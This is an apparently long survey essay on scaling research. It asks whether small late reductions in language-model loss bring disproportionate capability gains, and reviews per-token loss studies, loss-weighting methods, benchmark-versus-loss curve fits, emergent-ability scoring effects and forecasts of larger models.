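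In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett called the method "a very speculative framework" and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting. One commenter asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are probably worse than any GPT at predicting tokens. Barnett answered that the method depends on whether people can tell a long machine-written text from a human one, not on how well they predict tokens.

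### From loss to fatal errors

The judge's formula and the compounding formula turn out to be closely related. Take a step with one right answer, to which the model gives probability p. The entropy at that step is zero, so the model's entire loss there, −ln p, is excess. If the model picks its answers with the probabilities it assigns, the horizon at 50% success is

H = ln 2 / excess loss per step

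For such steps, halving the excess loss exactly doubles the horizon. But this excess loss is only for the steps that decide the task, whereas a scaling law describes the average loss over all text.

Sinha and colleagues compare models by size, Ord and Zhao each study finished agents without reference to their losses, and Barnett and Besiroglu calculate how soon a judge could detect a model, not how soon the model fails. None of them shows that halving a model's excess loss halves its rate of fatal errors.

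A model's loss and the length of the tasks it can complete may not improve together. Suppose a model has an excess loss of 0.2 nats per token, of which 0.01 comes from slips in reasoning and the rest from names, style and stray facts. Further training might halve the excess by improving only the model's predictions of names and style, which would leave its reasoning no better. If training instead removed half of the reasoning slips and changed nothing else, the total excess would fall by only 2.5%, but the model could complete pure reasoning tasks twice as long.

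The failure rate appears to have fallen much faster than excess loss. In METR's first measurements, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which on the half-life model means that the failure rate halved in that time. At the rates of growth in computing power and improvement in algorithms that Ord cites in *The Scaling Paradox*, excess loss would halve only about every two years. If both figures are roughly right, post-training and better tools could explain the difference, and so could large improvements on a few decisive tokens that barely affect the average loss.

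## Token-by-token studies of where late improvements fall

The average loss can fall by 0.01 nats because a model predicts every token slightly better, or because it predicts one token in a hundred better by a whole nat. The last-bits claim requires something like the second case, and the improved tokens must be ones that take reasoning. If they are mostly rare names and dates, nostalgebraist's memorisation objection is stronger. Some tokens, such as the digits of a random serial number, are noise that no model will ever predict. Several research groups have recorded the loss on each token separately, rather than only the average.

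### Four paths a token's loss can take

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) further trained TinyLlama, a finished language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 tokens of held-out text. They then sorted these tokens by how their loss had changed.

| Path of the loss | Share of tokens |
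|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| From high to low | 26% |
| From low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Lin and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the tokens improved notably while average loss was falling, and one in eight got worse. They think the persistently hard tokens are probably unpredictable by nature. They also found that many of the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating were noisy.

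But a token's loss can stay high either because the token is random, as with the next digit of a serial number, or because it is too hard for the model to predict, as with the next line of a difficult proof. A small model's loss can't distinguish these cases, so the 11% could include some of the deep tokens that Gwern had in mind. TinyLlama was also moving from general text to mathematics, so some of the 26% may reflect its adjustment to a new subject.

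### One main drop per token

Wang and colleagues followed tokens through training from the start. In their longest run, a model with 1.5 billion parameters read 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English web text, books, papers, mathematics and code. To the loss of each held-out token they fitted an S-shaped curve:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the training step, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is the token's learning time, the step at which half the drop has happened. A token whose loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2 has a Δ of 0.8, and at step τ its loss is 1.6.

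Researchers considered three explanations for why the average loss follows a power law. The power law might come from the training procedure and its random noise, each token's loss might itself follow a power law, or the losses of different tokens might drop at different times. When they repeated a run with other random seeds, each token's loss dropped at about the same point as before, which counts against the first explanation. The losses of single tokens did not look like power laws, which counts against the second.

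The third explanation fitted well. Wang and colleagues divided the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and lined up the drops in loss. The average drop had nearly the same shape in every group. The early groups held many tokens and the later ones progressively fewer, in a long tail close to a power law. Using only this distribution and one average drop, they reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell.

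The same held in 50 runs with different amounts of text and 60 runs with different model sizes. The largest models, with about 6 billion parameters, were trained on only 10 billion tokens each, so none of the runs comes near the scale at which current systems are trained.

Across seven kinds of text, the median drop in a token's loss (Δ) was between 0.79 and 0.86. If late drops are about as large as early ones, a fall of 0.01 in the average loss means that roughly one token in eighty has dropped, whether early or late in training. The loss curve then flattens because fewer tokens are dropping at any time. This would support Gwern against the view that late training improves every token slightly. But as in the quantization model, a late reduction would cover about as many tokens as an early one of the same size, so any extra value would have to come from which tokens improve.

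The fitted curve allows only one drop per token, but most tokens in the tests of the quantization model had several. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a way to extract the main drop from noisy data. Averaging over many tokens could hide smaller drops before or after it.

### What late-learned tokens have in common

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare average learning times across groups of tokens in three ways.

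- Models learn tokens in books, papers and general web text first. Mathematics and knowledge-oriented text come in the middle. Question answering, explicit reasoning and code come later, and code comes last.
- Frequent tokens come early and rare ones much later.
- Some tokens need only a few preceding words, while others need a long stretch of text. Wang and colleagues measured how much context a token needs before the model predicts it 90% as well as with the full context. The more it needs, the later the model learns it, and the trend continues beyond 256 tokens.

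The order of the domains mildly favours reasoning over facts, since knowledge-rich text comes before reasoning-rich text. But the effect of frequency favours facts, because rare tokens include most names. The effect of context length fits both Gwern's order of learning and the theory that late gains come from more distant text.

These properties overlap, but the comparisons examine them one at a time. A variable name in a program may be rare, belong to code and depend on a definition 300 tokens back, yet predicting it may require only copying. The averages also don't show which kinds of text make up the late tail. Code may have the latest average, but general web text may still supply most of the late tokens if there is much more of it.

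An artificial task in the same paper separates depth from frequency better. A small model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations, in which numbers wrap around after 22 as hours do after 12. The paper measures length, and longer expressions need more intermediate operations. Each length was equally common in the training data, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. Any single long expression is rarer than a short one because there are far more long ones, but that would not matter for a model that had learned the general method. This is fairly clean evidence that needing more steps can delay learning.

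The average loss in this experiment fell in nearly a straight line. A power law in real text therefore probably reflects the text's mixture of easy and hard patterns, as the theories of skills and facts both assume. The experiment doesn't show how much of that mixture is reasoning.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how easily depth can be mistaken for noise. They resumed training partway through and gave random wrong answers to some of the expressions that the model never learned in the original run. These made up 5% of the training examples. Over the next 10,000 steps, the loss on held-out examples hardly changed. Each of those expressions has an exact answer, but at that stage the model learned no more from the right answers than from wrong ones.

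The training mixture also affects which improvements come late. When Wang and colleagues shifted a tenth of the sampling towards examples that the model was about to learn, the model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast after a quarter of the run and 5.6 times as fast after three-quarters. On real text, a similar method gave a speed-up of 11%. A developer who adds more worked proofs may therefore make reasoning improve earlier in training, and the same loss would then correspond to different abilities.

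### Difficult tokens that a model can still learn

Before training, developers fill a model with small random numbers. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) made these starting values much smaller than usual, reducing their typical size from about 0.022 to 0.0005 for a layer with 2,048 inputs. At first this lowered the loss of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by only 0.003. Two common design choices had reduced the benefit, and after correcting both, they obtained a clearly larger gain that persisted as models grew.

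To find where the gain fell, they compared the probabilities that the two kinds of model gave to the right token, over 4 billion tokens of held-out text:

gain = 2 × (p_small − p_standard) / (p_small + p_standard)

A rise from 20% to 30% scores 0.4 on this measure, and a rise from 90% to 95% scores 0.05. Most tokens changed little or got slightly worse, while a minority improved a lot. Hang and colleagues then ranked the tokens by difficulty, measured by the two models' average loss, and split them into ten equal groups. The gain was greatest on moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller on the hardest, which they describe as mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols.

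Part of this pattern follows from how the gain is measured. If the standard model already gives a token 95% probability, even a perfect model scores only 0.05, so easy tokens could never have shown much gain. The lower gain on the hardest tokens is more informative because the measure leaves plenty of room for improvement there. It suggests that when a change to training lowers the loss, the benefit falls mainly on tokens the model is just able to learn. That fits the arithmetic experiment, where the useful examples to add were those near their learning time.

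Hang and colleagues interpret the improved tokens as those requiring reasoning from context. Their example is a short derivation about a quadratic function, in which the better model gives higher probabilities to the derivative, the slope, the zero-slope condition, and the resulting critical point. One passage is weak evidence for a claim about 4 billion tokens. The benchmark results also support their interpretation only partly. With small starting values, the model's score rose from 2.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also from 8.8% to 13.0% on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. It rose only 1.3 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The study compares two ways of initializing a model, so it is only indirect evidence about early and late training.

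A token's difficulty is also a poor guide to its importance. After "the house was very", a writer may put "big" or "large", and even a perfect understanding of the story wouldn't be enough to predict which. Improvement on such a token might mean that the model has learned the writer's habits. Easy steps can determine whether a model succeeds at a task, as they did in the running totals that Sinha and colleagues used. Ranking tokens by loss to choose which to study would put those steps near the bottom.

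### Gains that cancel

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that a model's loss curve bends abruptly early in training, after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps in most of their models. On logarithmic axes, the curve is nearly straight on both sides of the bend, steep before it and shallow after. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found the same bend in two published models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

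The slowdown could occur because the loss on each token changes less, or because setbacks on some tokens increasingly cancel improvements on others. To distinguish these explanations, Mircea and colleagues compared each token's loss at one step with its loss at twice that step. If M is the average size of the change, whether up or down, and D is the share that cancels, the net change in the average loss is M × (1 − D). The first two rows below give their approximate figures for the start and end of the slowdown, and the other rows are calculated from these.

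| Nats per token | Start of the slowdown | End of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, up or down (M) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Share that cancels (D) | 50% | 95% |
| Total improvement | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Total worsening | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Net fall in loss | 0.375 | 0.025 |

Net progress drops fifteenfold. A factor of ten comes from worsening on some tokens cancelling improvement on others, and only a factor of 1.5 from smaller changes. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and attribute it to conflicting training signals, where parameter updates that would help one token increasingly harm another.

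A net fall of 0.025 nats can thus hide improvements ten times as large. This is one way a nearly flat loss curve could hide rapid change in what a model can do, as the last-bits claim requires. But the setbacks are almost as large, and the measure counts all tokens alike, so it doesn't show whether models are getting better at logic and worse at spelling, or better at surnames and worse at logic. Some of these changes are also temporary. When Mircea and colleagues compare checkpoints further apart, the improvements and setbacks cancel less, which suggests that the loss on many tokens rises and falls repeatedly. Such changes appear as fluctuations around a plateau in the curves that Wang and colleagues fit.

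Larger models suffer less from this. After the bend, doubling the training steps cuts the total loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 3.6% in the one with 7 billion parameters. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more parameters on which the signals from different tokens agree, so it can improve one prediction with less harm to others. If so, a larger model keeps more of what it has already learned, as well as having more room for rarer patterns.

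### Weighting tokens by their use

Plain loss counts every token equally, so researchers have tried to give more weight to the useful ones. To do this during training, Lin and colleagues first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics. For each token of ordinary mathematical web text, they then subtracted the reference model's loss from that of the model in training. A large difference marks a token that the reference model can predict and the other model can't yet. They trained that other model only on the 60% of tokens with the largest differences. This removes random tokens, which both models predict badly, and tokens that both already predict well.

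After this selective training, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% on nine tests, most of them in mathematics, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. Its accuracy on two of the tests rose as its loss on the selected tokens fell, but lower loss on the remaining tokens did not bring higher accuracy. This pattern comes from five checkpoints, but it is a direct example of a task depending on one part of the loss and not another.

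Much of the advantage may come from the curated mathematics, which helps determine the tokens used in training. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web text instead, the average over six tests rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%. The selected tokens were also mostly mathematical, so their loss could track mathematics scores as much because of their subject as because of any reasoning.

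Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, looked for weights that would make loss predict benchmark scores across more than 50 published models. For a model m, they replace the average loss with

C = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of characters and wᵢ is the weight of token i. An S-shaped curve then converts C into a predicted score. The weights come from a small language model with one added layer, which Ge and colleagues adjust until the predicted scores match the real ones. They fitted the weights on small models and tested them on larger ones. The table converts their squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

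| Benchmark | What it tests | Error with plain loss | Error with weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 15 | 4 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 24 | 5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 8 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 16 | 6 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exam questions | 16 | 6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 6 | 7 |

Plain loss, which weights every token equally, did as well as unequal weights only on HellaSwag, the test most like ordinary text prediction. It did worst on mathematics and hard reasoning, the abilities that matter most for the claim that small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains. These results suggest that the same reduction in loss matters more on some tokens than on others, which helps explain how models with equal loss can have different scores.

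In a puzzle where people repeatedly swap coloured balls, the weights that Ge and colleagues fitted for BBH highlight tokens that depend on keeping track of who holds which ball. This is not independent proof that reasoning tokens drive the scores, because the weights come from those scores. The 550 texts also come from the same benchmarks, so the method could favour models familiar with their format. Testing on larger models reduces these concerns somewhat, although most of the larger models come from the same families as the small ones or from close successors.

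The weights also don't show when a model improves on heavily weighted tokens, because the main comparison is between finished models. A researcher could use Wang and colleagues' method to measure when a model learns those tokens. If they clustered in the late tail, that would be much better evidence for the last-bits claim than either lateness or weight alone.

### More parameters for facts, more text for code

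A developer can reach a given loss with a larger model or with more training text, and the two methods may produce different abilities. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computing power. At each level they varied the balance between model size and amount of training text, then found which size gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions and which gave the lowest loss on code. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define.

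Compared with the usual optimum, the best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on less text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more. The training data might have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied these shares at the smallest amount of computing power they tested. Increasing the share of either kind of text increased the best model size for the matching task, but at equal shares the best model for knowledge questions was still larger than the best model for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

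This makes the memorisation objection more specific. Facts probably make up more of a late reduction in loss when it comes from a larger model, and patterns like those in code probably make up more of it when it comes from more text. But code is an imperfect stand-in, because predicting it also takes knowledge of syntax and common libraries. The difference was also clearest at low computing power, so it may be smaller in the largest models.

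The choice of text used to measure the loss has a similar effect. Roberts and colleagues found that the best number of parameters varied by more than 30% between validation texts at the smallest amount of compute, and still by more than 10% at each of the three largest.

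## Benchmark scores plotted against loss

If small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains, a graph of benchmark scores against loss should get steeper as loss falls. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers have plotted scores on dozens of benchmarks against the losses of several hundred models and fitted straight lines, exponential curves, thresholds and S-shaped curves to the results. On a straight line, each reduction of a hundredth of a nat adds the same number of points, whether early or late. The other shapes all steepen somewhere, but the S-shaped curve flattens again as scores approach 100%.

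### A straight line through 31 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They sorted the benchmarks into three areas and measured each model's loss on text from the same area: web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They used recent text because it was less likely to have been in the models' training data. They measured loss in bits per character because the models divide text into tokens differently, and gave every model 1,900 tokens of context.

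In each area, the average score rose almost in a straight line as loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. Most individual benchmarks also showed a roughly straight-line relationship. The models differed in size, design, tokenizer and training text, so this is good evidence that loss on relevant text tracks ability across many kinds of model.

The correlation between loss and score is much weaker evidence that returns are constant, because a curve can stay close to a straight line. Suppose scores rise exponentially as loss falls, and a small reduction raises the score ten times as much at the low end of the loss range as at the high end. If the models' losses are spread evenly over that range, the correlation is still −0.96.

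Huang and colleagues also compared only well-trained models, because weaker models have low, noisy scores. This is sensible, but it removes the part of the graph where a bend is most likely to appear.

### Curves that get steeper

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, included much weaker models. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They averaged each model's error rate over 17 tasks and fitted the formula

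error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

L is the loss on held-out web text, and ε, k and γ are positive constants. A model with a very high loss has an error rate close to ε. Differentiating the formula gives the value of a small reduction in loss:

d(error)/dL = kγ × exp(−γL)

The right-hand side grows as the loss L falls, so each equal cut in loss removes more errors than the one before. The drop in error per unit of loss doubles every time L falls by 0.69/γ.

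The formula uses the total loss and contains no floor, so nothing special happens near one, even though its results resemble what the last-bits claim predicts. The table below applies the formula to the four losses of the invented models in the first section. The floor is again 1.6, and the constants are also invented (ε = 0.8, k = 3, γ = 1).

| Loss | Excess loss | Score | Points gained per unit of loss | Points gained per halving of excess |
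|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 47.2% | – | – |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 60.6% | 33 | 13.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 69.6% | 45 | 9.0 |
| 1.7 | 0.1 | 74.8% | 52 | 5.2 |

The gain per unit of loss keeps rising as loss falls, but only towards a limit of 61 points at the floor. The gain per halving of the excess shrinks, and eventually each halving adds about half as many points as the one before, because it removes half as much loss. If each halving takes a hundred times the computing power, returns to computing power fall even faster than in the first section, where every halving added ten points. The gain per halving could stay constant only if the curve became infinitely steep at the floor. The last reductions in loss can therefore add few points even when the curve gets steeper throughout.

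Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They plotted average score against loss and concluded that "smaller decreases in loss lead to larger improvements in downstream accuracy", but they did not fit a curve to the plot.

Their average covers tasks in five categories, and on many of these tasks the smaller models did little better than guessing. The average may therefore steepen simply because tasks rise above the guessing level at different losses. As more tasks start to improve, the average gets steeper, even if each one then improves in a straight line. This explanation applies less well to the results of Gadre and colleagues, because they chose, from 46 tasks, the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored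 10 points above chance.

For programming, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, also found a curve that steepens. They first repeated the comparison by Huang and colleagues with newer programming models and saw no clear relation between loss and score, partly because of how the models formatted their answers. On one test, the scoring program could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. Xuyang and colleagues therefore trained each model briefly on examples in the format the benchmarks require, which cut that number to 1. They also added more programming languages and tested models on repairing code, explaining it and predicting its behaviour.

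After these changes, the logarithm of the average score rose in nearly a straight line as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.956. The score itself therefore follows a curve on which equal cuts in loss multiply it by about the same factor. If one cut raises the score from 20% to 30%, the next raises it to 45% and the one after that to 67.5%. A further cut would raise it to 101%, so the pattern must end before then. Xuyang and colleagues think the straight line found by Huang and colleagues was one end of this curve. The fit was worse for single kinds of task than for the average, and one multilingual benchmark hardly followed the pattern.

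### No gain until a threshold

On some tasks, scores don't seem to improve at first as loss falls. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of English and Chinese text. They all used the same text, tokenizer and design, so that their losses were comparable. The researchers tested the finished models on 12 datasets, and also tested the three main models at regular points during training.

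| Kind of task | Datasets | What happened as loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | Improved from the start |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | HellaSwag, ClozeT | Improved from the start |
| Answering questions about a given text | RACE, C3 | Improved from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | Improved from the start |
| School, college and professional exams | MMLU, C-Eval | Chance level until a loss of about 2.2, then a gradual rise |
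| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese | Chance level until a loss of about 2.2, then a gradual rise |

Each MMLU question has four options, and accuracy stayed around the 25% expected by chance until the loss fell below 2.2. The threshold was about the same for all four datasets, although the exams are multiple-choice and the word problems require a written answer. Twenty-eight smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on these four datasets while improving on the other eight.

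On these tasks, a late reduction in loss clearly raises scores more than an earlier reduction of the same size. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to difficulty. RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice questions, but RACE supplies the article containing the answers, while MMLU requires broad knowledge. The order in which the tasks improve loosely fits Gwern's, since pronouns and plausible continuations come before multi-step mathematics.

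However, the experiment doesn't show that the threshold is close to the floor. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the floors fitted to Chinchilla's data. Scores also improved gradually as loss fell below the threshold, and Du and colleagues warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

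Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers.

If an answer is n tokens long and only a perfect match counts, the compounding formula applies to its tokens. Written in terms of loss, it becomes

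success = exp(−n × average loss per answer token)

| Average loss per answer token | Success with 1 token | Success with 5 tokens | Success with 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 8% |

The model's predictions improve in the same way in every column, but a researcher who tests it only on 20-token answers will see no progress for a long time and then a sudden rise. Giving partial credit for each correct token would remove the jump. Gadre and colleagues point out that this formula is a special case of their own, with ε and k both equal to 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer, so longer answers produce steeper curves.

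This argument makes it less likely that something new appears inside a model when its score jumps. The gain is still just as useful, because many real tasks, such as proofs and programs, are also all-or-nothing.

Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule could explain their threshold. They measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, instead of counting right answers. That probability also stayed at the guessing level until the loss reached the threshold.

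They then tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The score started to fall earlier. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, while one that picks an option at random with full confidence averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve its score a good deal just by becoming less sure of its guesses. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so they showed no knowledge of the answers. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect on these two tests.

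Reductions in loss can also change benchmark performance while the average score stays flat, because gains on some questions can offset declines on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. These changes offset each other at first, so the overall score barely moved. It jumped when scores on easy questions began to rise again.

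### The S-shaped curve

A score can't stay much below the guessing level or rise above 100%, so a curve that covers a wide range of losses should flatten at both ends. Several recent papers use a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues used one to convert their weighted loss into scores, and Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, use this version:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(a(L − b)))

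Here g is the score from guessing, b is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and 100%, and a sets the curve's steepness. The table gives points on the curve for questions with four options (g = 25%). Loss falls by 1/a from each row to the next.

| Loss | Score | Points gained | Error rate | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b + 3/a | 28.6% | – | 71.4% | – |
| b + 2/a | 33.9% | 5.4 | 66.1% | 8% |
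| b + 1/a | 45.2% | 11.2 | 54.8% | 17% |
| b | 62.5% | 17.3 | 37.5% | 32% |
| b − 1/a | 79.8% | 17.3 | 20.2% | 46% |
| b − 2/a | 91.1% | 11.2 | 8.9% | 56% |
| b − 3/a | 96.4% | 5.4 | 3.6% | 60% |

As loss falls, equal cuts add more and more points to the score until the midpoint of the curve, then fewer and fewer. The share of remaining errors that each cut removes, however, keeps rising towards a limit of 63%. The same curve therefore supports opposite conclusions about late reductions, depending on which measure is used. A rise from 91% to 96% is a modest gain for someone who asks single questions and checks the answers. But when every step of a task must succeed, the same rise makes tasks about two and a half times as long feasible.

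The other shapes could all be parts of the sigmoid. At losses well above its midpoint, the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential that Gadre and colleagues fitted to their mostly small models. Around the midpoint it is nearly straight, like the line that Huang and colleagues found for well-trained models. At the highest losses, the gains are too small to measure, so the curve would look flat, as it does before a threshold. For example, on a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which would hide the first small improvements. This is only one interpretation, since the studies used different models, tasks and texts. A smooth start also fits less well with the flat probabilities that Du and colleagues measured.

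Sun and colleagues fitted sigmoids to scores on 16 benchmarks, grouped into six areas such as knowledge, code generation and reasoning. The fits worked poorly with loss on ordinary held-out text. Results from models with different designs and mixtures of training text did not fall on one curve, and switching the training text partway through a run abruptly changed the relation between loss and score.

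The researchers therefore created new text for measuring loss. A language model extracted the concepts and patterns of reasoning behind the benchmark questions, and a search program found web pages about them. A second model removed irrelevant pages, and the first model rewrote the rest as questions, analyses and solutions. With loss measured on this text, the fitted curves typically missed the benchmark scores by about 4 percentage points, and the relation between loss and score stayed nearly the same when the training text changed. The close match is partly to be expected, because the text was derived from the benchmark questions. But the result shows that a loss-to-score curve depends on the kind of text used to measure loss. If loss were measured on another kind, the same model could appear to be on a steeper or flatter part of its curve.

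### Forecasting larger models

A formula that fits existing models may still predict new ones poorly, so a better test is to forecast models left out of the fit. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using models that together took about a twentieth as much computing power to train. For one of their three collections of training text, the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value.

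Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On the same collection, they were off by 5% for ARC-Easy (school science questions), 14% for LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and 26% for HellaSwag. On another collection, the HellaSwag forecast was off by 80%. The accuracy of the average forecast also depended on a single model. When Gadre and colleagues left their largest fitted model (1.4 billion parameters) out of the curve relating loss to error, the average forecast was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%. The models with the lowest losses largely determine how steep the fitted curve is, and each study has only a few of them.

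Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out and predicted scores directly from computing power. They carried out 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. If a tenfold increase in computing power halves −ln Q, then Q rises to its square root. A score of 10% would rise to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases. The gains are 22, 25, 19 and 12 percentage points, so even the gain per tenfold increase eventually shrinks.

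Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to smaller training runs and used it to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. In their comparison of methods, the direct forecasts were off by 2.0% on average. Two-stage forecasts, which first predicted the loss and then converted it into a score, were off by 6.4% when the conversion used a sigmoid and 6.7% when it used a straight line.

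Loss can still be a useful guide to ability, since their measures of loss were closely related to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues explain that errors in the first stage grow in the second. Forecasting is therefore harder where the score rises steeply as loss falls, because a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted score.

The training text mattered here too. Their main mixture contained web pages, code and mathematics. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on several general tests still improved predictably as loss fell, but scores on code and mathematics, which this text hardly covers, stayed at the level of guessing, at least at the sizes they tried.

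Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether a model's accuracy at a given loss depends on how it reached that loss. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh text only, on the same text repeated many times, or on fresh text mixed with paraphrases of it. They plotted average accuracy on five language tests against loss on held-out documents, and all the models fell on a single curve. A given reduction in loss therefore came with about the same gain in accuracy whether the model was trained on repeated or fresh text.

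Models this small answer almost no mathematics, programming or trivia questions correctly, so Qin and colleagues instead measured the models' loss on the correct answers for those benchmarks. That loss also followed one curve. Their results support using loss as a common measure for small models, but they come from the part of the loss range furthest from the floor.

Other work suggests that scores on single tasks are harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that scores improved predictably on only 39% of tasks. The more successful forecasts did better partly because of the tasks and models they included. Gadre and colleagues used tasks on which small models had already made progress, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Both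 choices reduce noise but exclude cases in which falling loss has not yet improved scores.

A smooth curve for a whole benchmark doesn't show that any particular skill improves smoothly. Krajewski and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI based the forecast on models that had used a thousandth of the computing power. The average score followed a smooth trend, although larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on individual problems.

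### Bounded scores and the lack of models near the floor

The flat end of an S-shaped curve may reflect the test more than the models. Once a model answers nearly every school mathematics problem correctly, further progress towards research mathematics can barely raise its score. Ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can also keep the highest possible score below 100%. Scores on a harder benchmark would start to rise at about the loss where scores on the easier one level off.

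The choice of benchmark can therefore make the latest reductions in loss look valuable or almost worthless. At a given loss, scores may be close to the maximum on one test, rising steeply on another, and still at the guessing level on a third. Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because how steeply the average rises depends on how many tests of each difficulty the researcher includes. To find out whether returns grow as loss approaches the floor, researchers would need tests that cover a wide range of difficulty and a way to compare the value of progress on each.

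They would also need models close to the floor, but many of the models in these experiments were small. The fitted floor also depends on which training runs are included. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they obtained a floor of 0.17, compared with 1.45 when they used all their runs. Neither the curves nor the floors are certain enough to show how much capability a model gains by removing the last tenth of the excess loss.

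One of the few tests with loss close to a fitted floor used images. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan and colleagues trained models of increasing size to generate images, then trained them further to classify images by what they show. As the models grew, their loss on generating images levelled off, but their classification continued to improve smoothly.

This is close to what the last-bits claim predicts. Most of the loss on an image comes from fine detail such as texture, so recognizing what the picture shows may reduce the loss very little. But the models were trained further on labelled pictures before their classification was scored, and a larger model may learn more from the labels. The experiment shows that a useful ability can keep growing while the loss curve is almost flat, but not that the last small reductions in loss caused that growth.

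## Comparisons of models that have the same loss

If lower loss makes models more capable, two models with the same loss should be equally capable, however their developers built them. Comparing such models is a better test than correlating loss with scores, because developers usually lower the loss by adding computing power, which might also raise scores in other ways. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Among children with the same shoe size, the older ones would still tend to read better, which would show that shoe size isn't the cause.

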